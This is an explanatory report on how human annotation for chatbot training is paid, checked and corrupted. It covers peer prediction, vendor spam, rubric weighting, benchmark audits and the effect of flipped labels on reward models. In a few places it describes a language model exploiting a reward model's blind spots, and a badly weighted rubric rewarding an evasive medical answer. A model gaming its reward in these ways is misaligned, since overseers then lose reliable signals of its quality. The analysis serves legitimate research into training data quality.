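Paying raters for agreeing with each other can reward superficial judgments, a problem that predates chatbots. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. The students could match each other's grades by glancing only at length, formatting and grammatical errors, and a payment rule that uses only their reports can't distinguish this from agreement about quality. The paper proves that such a rule, without advance knowledge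 of how careful judgments are distributed, can't guarantee that honest, careful reporting pays everyone best.

Gao and colleagues add a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, who can grade some of the essays that students are grading. One option is to pay students for matching the trusted grade when there is one and to use peer prediction for the other essays. A simpler option keeps the payment for matching but pays a flat amount for the other essays. They prove that, for every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of, the simpler option needs fewer trusted grades to achieve their guarantee of honest work.

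Peer prediction can increase the number of items a vendor has to check if annotators copy one another. In the chatbot example, suppose careful work costs an annotator 5 cents an item and raises the chance of matching an expert who is always right from 80% to 90%. The vendor pays $5 for each match on the items it checks. If it pays a flat rate on unchecked items, it has to check at least 10% of items to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose it instead pays $1 times the peer-prediction reward on unchecked items, and all the other annotators are copying. An annotator who stops copying then loses 26 cents in pay on each unchecked item, so the vendor has to check about 41% of items to make careful work worthwhile. If all the others were careful, it wouldn't have to check any. A vendor that doesn't know how many annotators are copying therefore can't tell how many items it has to check.

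Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed, but Gao and colleagues used them for three years in a large class and reported that they worked. Gao and colleagues also cite three peer prediction experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which people coordinated on uninformative answers. Whether random checks suit a particular project depends on how much a trusted answer costs and how decisive it is. When annotators label a close preference pair, unlike when they grade an essay, an expert's choice reveals little about how careful they were.

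A laboratory can partly repair peer prediction by discounting agreement that could come from copying a chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their version of this on MultiPref by replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters, some of whom copied GPT-4. On average, a real annotator scored higher than a cheater in 85% of comparisons, against 65–70% for four other methods, including Dawid and Skene's. In the least favorable tenth of cheater mixtures, the other methods fell to 45% or less, so a cheater would usually have outscored a real annotator. The new method stayed at about 77% or above in nine-tenths of the trials. But even at 85%, if pay followed these scores, a cheater would earn more than an honest annotator in about one comparison in seven.

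Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule also causes problems on matters of taste, because they designed it for questions with a right answer. A laboratory that used it on preferences would be paying people to predict the majority. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer warm answers and 20% prefer brisk ones. An annotator who honestly reports preferring brisk answers matches a typical colleague 20% of the time and earns 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3. By pretending to prefer warm ones, the same person would earn 0.3.

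### The vendor as its own inspector

The laboratory has much the same problem with the vendor that the vendor has with annotators. The laboratory usually pays the vendor to deliver an agreed amount of work on time, and the vendor inspects that work first. If the vendor finds bad labels, it loses money and may delay the batch by discarding them, but it loses nothing by delivering them unless the laboratory notices.

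Suppose a vendor learns that 800 of the 10,000 labels in a batch were guesses, and replacing them would cost $4 each, or $3,200. If the items have right answers, the guesses raise the error rate by up to four percentage points. A laboratory that audits 100 labels has a margin of error of about four points, so it could easily miss the difference. The vendor's main reason to replace the labels is therefore the hope of further contracts. This can be a strong reason when the customer takes part in the inspection, as NVIDIA's team did when Scale AI collected HelpSteer2.

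The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about a less orderly Scale AI project, "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes Inc.'s report. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

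Former contractors told Inc. that many of the spammers were paid because Scale couldn't catch them all. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides a computer's location. A former queue manager, whose job was to approve contributors' work, said nobody verified the degrees customers required. The manager also recalled that Scale's allocation team had "dumped 800 spammers" into one group, where they spammed every task.

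Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would exclude honest people there and miss spammers who hid their location. Supervisors were also advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-written text.

A Scale spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before delivery to customers. Scale could have paid some spammers and still discarded their work. The documents are good evidence that spam entered Scale's pipeline, but they don't show how much reached Google. A vendor's account of its own filter can't show what the filter missed, but Google could have estimated the amount by checking a random sample of what it received. Landymore wonders whether the spam might explain errors in Google's AI search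 summaries, but offers no evidence of a connection.

### Time limits, waiting and account sales

Some annotators don't have time to be careful. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors who rated answers for Google's chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes. At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical reading speed, an annotator would need two minutes and 45 seconds to read a 60-word prompt and two 300-word answers. That leaves 15 seconds to check facts and decide. A contract that pays for accuracy can't do much about this, and a supervisor who saw a low score couldn't tell from it whether the annotator was rushed or careless.

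*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025) suggests that the problem is more widespread. For the report, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of the workers who receive an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and without that training even a careful worker can choose badly.

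The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. At the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours a week would lower the effective hourly rate to about $11.76. Unpaid waiting would also give workers a reason to rush through available tasks if others were competing for them.

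In the same survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, which supports Liu and colleagues' assumption that annotators dislike risk. Tying their pay to a noisy measure of quality could therefore be expensive for the company and hard on the annotators.

These percentages describe only the workers who answered the survey. Participation in the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was voluntary, and respondents were told that the results would support organizations "working to build worker power", so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. At least one interviewee rated Google search results, which is a different task from comparing chatbot answers. The report argues that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems, but a survey of workers' experiences can't measure the accuracy of their labels. The pay is far below the $50 an hour on Project Lily, so conditions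 differ between projects.

A vendor may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, has reported on the sale of verified accounts for data-work platforms. The buyer gets the seller's credentials and quality record, so the vendor's estimate of the account's reliability is based on someone else's work. Reissuing items the account labeled before the sale might reveal the change, since two people usually agree with each other less often than one person agrees with their own earlier labels.

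Stricter identity checks would also help, but they intrude on annotators' privacy. *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is a summary, written by ChatGPT, of a case against Scale AI under European data-protection law. It reports that noyb objects to invasive biometric checks and extensive tracking on Outlier, a Scale platform, and to unanswered requests from workers for their own data. Regulators have yet to decide on these allegations.

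### What higher pay would change

Higher pay could improve labels by attracting more capable annotators or by making the same annotators more careful. In Liu and colleagues' model, a higher fixed wage has little direct effect on care, because the annotator keeps it whatever the checks show. Outside the model, a higher wage gives annotators more to lose if they are dismissed.

Pay varies enough between vendors to affect who applies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey of advertised pay by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compared platforms on December 4, 2026, for roles open to US residents. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These are offers rather than earnings, and this broad category probably includes jobs that need very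 different qualifications. If Surge AI's labels turned out to be better, we could not tell from this comparison whether its annotators were more skilled or tried harder.

An experiment could separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who applies. A vendor might advertise the same job to some people at $20 an hour and to others at $40, then raise half of those who accepted $20 to $40 before they started. Suppose the people who stayed at $20 were 75% accurate, those who got the raise were 78% accurate, and those who had applied at $40 were 85% accurate. The raise would have added three points through effort, and the higher advertised rate another seven by attracting different people. The vendor should run the test for several weeks, because gratitude for an unexpected raise may wear off.

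A bonus did not improve the work in Hettiachchi and colleagues' face-marking task, but that task was short and had right answers, so the result may not apply to weeks of preference labeling. Liu and colleagues paid a bonus in their gold-question experiment on Prolific, but everyone had the same chance to earn it, so the study can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

Higher pay can also attract people who are good at faking qualifications, since a vendor that raises its rates without checking degrees increases the reward for pretending to have one. Bulba was supposed to be expert work, and a former contributor told Inc. that people "made so much money" from it.

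### Deliberate bad ratings

Pay has even less influence on an annotator who wants the model to get worse. The contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one called the second practice active sabotage of the training. The contractor had at first felt guilty about doing this kind of work at all. Choosing at random saves effort, as Liu and colleagues' model would predict, but picking the worst answer takes about as much reading as picking the best.

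Pay based on consistent answers to repeated items would reward consistently bad choices, so a vendor would need gold questions to penalize them. The contractor's account is anonymous and contains no information about how common sabotage is. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These beliefs might give some workers a motive for sabotage, but the survey's published summary gives no figure for deliberately bad work.

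## Checking expert-written tasks and rubrics

The best-paid annotators are professionals, and many of them now write tasks and rubrics, which need different checks from preference pairs.

### From a task to a reward

A professional starts with a request that someone in their occupation might receive and adds any files the job requires. They write or describe an ideal answer, then turn what makes it good into a rubric with points for each criterion. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the head of the vendor Mercor compares this to a professor's rubric for an essay or a poem.

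During training, the model writes several answers to the task. A second model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, uses the simplest reward, which is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. If criterion *i* carries *w*ᵢ points, and *v*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the weighted version is

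$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A common training method then compares the answers to the same task with each other and makes the above-average ones more likely.

Suppose a pharmacist writes a task in which a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A says no, because the combination can cause serious bleeding, and suggests acetaminophen. Answer B says that medicines can interact and that the patient should ask a doctor.

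| Criterion | Sensible points | Bad points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen because of bleeding | 6 | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | Met | Met |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor | 2 | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Reward for A | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/20 = 0.50 | | |
| Reward for B | 3/12 = 0.25 | 11/20 = 0.55 | | |

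One overweighted criterion is enough to put the evasive answer ahead, and training on that reward would teach the model to be evasive. The evasive answer can also win when the weights are equal. If the rubric also had criteria for asking a pharmacist and for not relying on a chatbot, an answer that did all three in plain language would meet four of six criteria, while A would meet three.

A bad weight on a rubric criterion matters only if the model's answers differ on that criterion. If every answer tells the patient to ask a doctor, the ten points for that advice don't change the ranking. A reviewer needs to see the rubric applied to real answers to tell how much harm the weight will do.

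One mistaken criterion can affect the rewards for many answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. The model went through the prompts five times and wrote eight answers to each prompt every time, so one bad criterion would have affected the rewards of 40 answers. On separate prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best version of the model. The scores also came from the rubrics, so they would not have revealed a mistaken criterion.

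### Where a rubric goes wrong

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, separates the question of whether a rubric is well constructed from whether the grader applies it faithfully. The pharmacist's rubric could fail in either way.

If the pharmacist wrongly believed that ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin, the ideal answer would contain that error, and so would the criteria based on it. Correct answers would lose points, and the model would earn a high reward only by repeating the pharmacist's mistake.

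A missing criterion is harder to notice. No criterion in the table covers the dose, so an answer that recommended a dangerous amount of acetaminophen would lose no points. Some qualities may be impossible to write as criteria. When the interviewer suggested that a rubric can't capture taste, Foody proposed having people with taste choose between pairs of answers instead.

A criterion can also reward an answer for mentioning a point even if it gets the substance wrong. If the first line of the table said only "mentions bleeding", an answer could earn the six points by saying that some people worry about bleeding but ibuprofen is fine. It is better to specify the advice the answer must give, and the pharmacist could add a penalty for calling the combination safe.

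The grader may misread even a well-worded criterion. It might give B the six points by accepting "medicines can interact" as a warning about bleeding.

### How often professionals agree

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how models answer health questions, using 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzes 60,896 physician judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same answer and criterion did not all agree. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. They actually agreed in about 78%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

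GDPval, another OpenAI test from 2025, uses longer tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a spreadsheet. Experts comparing a model's work with a professional's agreed with each other 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). If models won 40% of comparisons and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa about 0.40.

These values are slightly below the 0.46 that corresponds to the 73% agreement of InstructGPT's contractors, who had no comparable credentials. The professionals' tasks are much harder, so the lower values don't show that they were less careful, but a laboratory shouldn't expect credentials to produce agreement.

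Removing unusual physicians would hardly help either. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Discarding the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who seemed to be working within their own specialty did not disagree measurably less, but the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

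The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. A laboratory can ask the writer to add missing context, such as the patient's age or other medicines, though missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Automated graders come close to this modest standard. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. It did worse on work by OpenAI's capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. A lab that trains a model using a closely related grader could therefore reward tendencies the two models share.

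### Rubrics that models write

Because experts are expensive, several research teams have tried to generate rubrics automatically. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares generated rubrics with human-written ones on HealthBench and a set of research questions. Without examples, the models captured some of the general intent but missed detailed, clinically grounded criteria. Showing them human rubrics for similar questions helped most. Part of the comparison counts shared words and phrases, which is a harsh test because two physicians might also word the same requirement differently.

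The vendor Handshake AI tested whether answers get similar scores under generated and expert rubrics, which is closer to what matters in training. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that drafts several rubrics, tries them on sample answers, and uses the share of answers that pass each criterion to decide what to add or remove. Across five benchmarks, the method's scores were 9% better aligned with expert rubrics than those of the best competing automated method. A small model trained with its rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with a competitor's.

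Both gains are over other machine-written rubrics, so they don't show that a laboratory could do without the experts. The tests also use expert rubrics as the standard, so a generated rubric would lose points for leaving out an expert's mistake. Human authors would also benefit from trying their rubrics on sample answers, which would show the pharmacist that an evasive answer was scoring highest.

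### Audits of two expert-made tests

Laboratories don't publish error rates for the tasks they buy, but outsiders have checked some public test sets. Although these sets aren't training data, they depend on similar work, in which specialists write hard questions with reference answers or decide whether a task is fair.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts. The organizers offered prizes and accepted questions only if leading models failed them. Reviewers did not have to verify all of a question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

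In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It estimated that 29% of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects were likely wrong, plus or minus 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the check combined human review with AI analysis. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. Only a few atoms of oganesson have ever been made, and chemists predict it would be a solid rather than a gas.

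The maintainers replied in a revised version of their paper. They had experts review biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. For the whole public set, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. They argued that much of the gap came from how disagreements were counted, because their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question.

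They have a point, because a single reviewer can inflate the error rate by rejecting correct answers. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong, and the reviewer catches all of them but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer will flag 23.5% of the questions (15% + 8.5%), and more than a third of those will have correct answers. But the lower estimate is still nearly one question in five, in a set that experts wrote and other experts reviewed.

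The rule that leading models had to get each question wrong probably made this worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those are kept, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 21%. If models correctly answered 95% of the sound questions, it would be about half. Vendors face the same problem when a laboratory asks for training tasks that its current model can't do.

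In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam more thoroughly. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs, and the Alibaba team chose or combined them. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

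The 1,832 answers were not necessarily all wrong. Some questions needed clearer wording, and the team marked others uncertain when it lacked the expertise to judge them. After the corrections, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or answer the team had found faulty. This is encouraging but not independent evidence for the corrections, because the team had used model answers in its checking.

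SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Its tasks and the automated tests that grade them came from open-source projects. Three contracted engineers independently screened each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI presented the result as a more reliable measure of models' abilities (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

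- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function named `get_annotation`, although the task never mentioned that name.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task had not asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. The audit shows that at least 16% of all 500 problems were flawed, but the rate among the other 362 is unknown. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a test that can make its rivals look better. However, Epoch AI, an independent research group, also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

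Three reviews probably missed these flaws because they are hard to see by reading. To notice that a test is too narrow, an engineer has to imagine a correct solution that the test would reject. A model that attempts the problem 64 times can produce such solutions.

### Which checks are worth the money

Requiring credentials is sensible, but they are a weak check on any particular task. GDPval accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, required at least four years' experience, and used interviews, background checks and a quiz. That should exclude people who don't know the work, but a qualified person can still write an ambiguous request when tired. Foody said that Mercor has models review experts' rubrics, partly to catch people who are tired or not trying.

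Second reviews help, especially with unclear requests, but they don't catch every error. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between, but the experts who later graded the work still rated about 8% of tasks as underspecified. Reviewers who read the reference answer first may also accept its errors, as raters often accepted wrong suggestions from AI.

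An independent attempt avoids that problem, because the second expert has to do the task without seeing the answer. It should expose most wrong reference answers and missing instructions, at a much higher price. On the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. At median wages for those occupations, that is $361 and $86. If checking a task takes about as long as assessing an attempt, the bill for 1,000 tasks would be roughly:

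| Check | Cost for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| One review | $86,000 |
| Three reviews | $258,000 |
| One independent attempt, then a review to compare the answers | $447,000 |

Experienced specialists cost more than the median, so a laboratory would pay more than this.

Experts have fewer tasks to review if models attempt every task first and experts check only the ones that models keep failing. The SWE-bench audit worked this way and needed at least 828 first-round reviews to find 82 flawed problems, or about ten reviews per flawed problem. Giving all 500 problems six reviews each would have taken 3,000. Even so, OpenAI describes the work of finding these flaws as multiple extensive labeling campaigns.

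None of these audits measures the share of errors a check catches, because nobody knows how many errors remain. Three reviews weren't enough for SWE-bench Verified. The best evidence supports combining independent attempts at a task with a final expert decision. The expert is needed because an attempt that disagrees with the reference answer may itself be wrong.

Reviewing only failures also misses rubrics that are too generous. An answer that mentions bleeding and then recommends ibuprofen would score well under the badly worded criterion, so nobody would send it for review. Experts therefore also need to read some high-scoring answers.

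## How random label errors change a reward model

Some wrong labels get past every check and reach training. If the errors are random, their effect on a reward model can be roughly calculated.

### Smaller gaps and weaker evidence

Suppose that random mistakes reverse a fraction ε of the labels. If a fraction *p* of careful people prefer answer A, A keeps most of their labels and gains a few that should have gone to B:

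$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$$

If *p* is 80% and ε is 20%, A gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 68% of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, instead of 1.39. This is the same as the careful-share model with η = 1 − 2ε. Annotators with a careful share of 0.6 guess on 40% of the items, and half of those guesses reverse the label, so 20% of all labels are reversed.

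Random errors also reduce the information in each label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a theoretical guarantee in which the number of labels needed for the same precision grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, that is about 2.8 times as many labels as with no flips. Estimating *p* for a single pair at that rate takes 2.8 times as many if opinion is evenly split and 3.8 times as many if it is split 80–20.

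| Labels reversed (ε) | Share of labels for A | Learned gap | Labels needed, even split | Labels needed, 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6× | 1.9× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8× | 3.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3× | 9.2× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25× | 39× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A laboratory can use this table to decide what more accurate labels are worth. If a vendor cuts the flip rate on evenly split pairs from 20% to 10%, each label is worth about 1.8 times as much.

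Annotators who deliberately reverse their labels without a particular target, like the contractor who chose the worst answers, simply raise ε. If such people supply 5% of the labels and would otherwise have had the usual 20% flip rate, the overall rate rises to 23%. If they guessed instead, it would rise to 21.5%, so reversing raises the rate by twice as much as guessing. Targeted tampering by even a few annotators is a different problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that it may defeat methods designed for ordinary errors.

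### When the ranking survives

As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, the answer that most careful people prefer still gets most of the labels. With unlimited data and the same flip rate everywhere, a reward model therefore ranks every directly compared pair correctly, although it underestimates the gaps in reward between answers.

Random flips can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose answer X beats Z by a true gap of 3.0, while Y beats M by 1.39 and M beats Z by 1.39. Y is then 2.78 above Z, so X is slightly better than Y. At a flip rate of 20%, X appears to be only 1.22 above Z, while the two gaps between Y and Z appear to add up to 1.51. A reward model that fitted these comparisons exactly would rank Y above X.

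With little data, even direct comparisons can give the wrong result. If 11 people label a pair on which careful labelers would split 80–20, the majority will prefer the less popular answer about 1% of the time. If 20% of the labels are reversed, that rises to about 10%. A reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, which helps with common kinds of question but much less with rare ones.

An average flip rate may also not show where the errors are. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels on the easy three-quarters of a dataset and guess on the rest. The overall rate is still 20%, but the learned gap on an 80–20 pair is 1.05 if the pair is easy and zero if it is hard. More labels of the same kind would not help with the hard pairs. The ranking would reverse only if annotators were wrong more than half the time, which requires a shared mistake, not just carelessness.

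Label errors cause a final problem when the reward model guides training, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highest. Suppose it can write one good answer and 100 weaker ones, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest upward error among the weaker answers will typically be about 0.75. That is seldom enough to overcome a gap of 1.39 between the good answer and the weaker ones, but if flipped labels have shrunk the gap to 0.75, a weaker answer scores highest about half the time. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that training amplifies a reward model's errors, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's blind spots.

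### Experiments with added errors

Researchers usually test these effects by deliberately reversing labels. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this at Google for summaries and chatbot replies. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller language model then wrote pairs of answers, which the reward model labeled. The researchers corrupted some of these labels before training the small model on them with DPO.

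They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse. This fits the table, in which a label's value falls fastest in proportional terms as ε approaches 50%.

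The researchers also tried errors that were more common on close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall error rate. But these results are from small, old models, and the same reward model decided both which labels were correct and which answers won.

Other experiments found a similar decline. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to finish movie reviews positively after reversing 40% of 10,000 preference labels. With DPO, the average score for positive sentiment, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.88. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, it fell to 0.78. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got gradually worse as researchers randomized more of their HelpSteer2 labels. Scores on safety questions fell little unless all the labels were random, probably because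 preferences on those questions are clearer.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes uniform random flipping as a standard protocol. This method is easy to reproduce, but it gives every pair the same flip rate, so it doesn't cover the case where annotators guess mainly on hard items.

### Whether a fifth of labels are wrong

To place a real dataset in the table, a laboratory needs to know the dataset's error rate. Published estimates are often 20% or more. Gao and colleagues write that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, and Liu and colleagues, in their paper on annotator incentives, state that many datasets have had error rates above 20%.

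There is less evidence about human annotators than these statements suggest. Gao and colleagues' table of earlier results has only one row about people, which gives an error rate of 19–37% for crowd workers on the chatbot test MT-Bench. In the other rows, an AI judge or a reward model chose the answers. The four papers that Liu and colleagues cite are the sources for the reward-model rows, so they report errors made by models rather than by human annotators.

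Even a figure for human annotators may measure disagreement rather than error. The 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's annotators, for example, could come partly or entirely from differences of taste.

Pan and colleagues used a third definition. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and 48% in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The Anthropic figure covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the program evaluated each answer separately. If so, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled.

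Estimates for the Anthropic data therefore depend heavily on the method:

| What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|
| Workers' choices that differed from a researcher's | About 37% |
| AI-generated labels that Gao and colleagues' table counts as noisy | About 28–30% |
| Labels that Cleanlab flagged | 39% |
| Flip rate that worked best when Chowdhury and colleagues corrected for errors | 10% |

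The 10% figure is the lowest rate that Chowdhury and colleagues tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

The highest rates come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted a known reward 55% and 60% of the time on two datasets from a simulated robot hand, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. People were probably judging the movements by some other criterion, and calling their choices noise hides this.

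These figures don't establish that a fifth of the labels vendors sell are wrong. To estimate the error rate, a laboratory would have to give a random sample of labels to careful experts and separate the items with a right answer from matters of taste.

### Smoothing and correcting the loss

If a laboratory has a plausible error rate, it can change how the reward model learns from each label. Write *L* for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With a single label for a pair, *L* keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model that trains for long enough can become very confident in a wrong label. Label smoothing limits this by mixing in the opposite label:

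$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})$$

With ε at 20%, the loss on one label is smallest at a gap of 1.39, so a larger gap no longer reduces it. But smoothing also shrinks gaps that were already too small. In the earlier example, A has 68% of the labels, and smoothing lowers that to 61%, which gives a gap of only 0.44.

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite label instead:

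$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. The correction changes the 68% to (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%, which restores the gap of 1.39. But it can't recover the lost information, so the laboratory still needs the extra labels in the table.

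On the movie reviews with 40% of labels reversed, the average scores were:

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Smoothed | Corrected | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The corrected loss did so well partly because the researchers knew the exact flip rate and a positive review is easy to recognize. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where they did not know the rate, the gains were smaller. Ordinary DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model's by 45.8%, smoothing by 39.2% and the correction by 51.2%. Smoothing also did worse than ordinary DPO in the main test of *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), in 18 of 21 comparisons across three small models and seven benchmarks.

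Correcting for the wrong error rate can do harm. In the dataset where annotators reverse 10% of easy labels and guess on hard ones, the overall error rate is 20%. An easy 80–20 pair gets 74% of its labels for A, and correcting for a 20% error rate raises that to 90%, which exaggerates the gap to 2.20. The hard pairs stay at 50% because no correction can recover a preference from guesses.

A variant by largely the same team as the Cleanlab study, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimates a separate rate for each item. Their method works on single answers marked good or bad. It uses two rates for each answer *x*: μ(*x*), the chance that annotators mark it bad when it is good, and ν(*x*), the chance that they mark it good when it is bad. If annotators mark an answer good, its loss becomes

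$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\nu(x))\,L(\text{good}) - \mu(x)\,L(\text{bad})}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

If both rates equal ε, this is the earlier formula. A second model estimates the rates from a small set of clean labels, such as expert audits, by matching noisy examples to similar clean ones. Pan and colleagues prove that the correction is right on average if the rates are right, and report that it beat competing methods. But someone still has to label the clean set correctly, and experts are most likely to disagree on hard items.

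### Filtering suspicious labels

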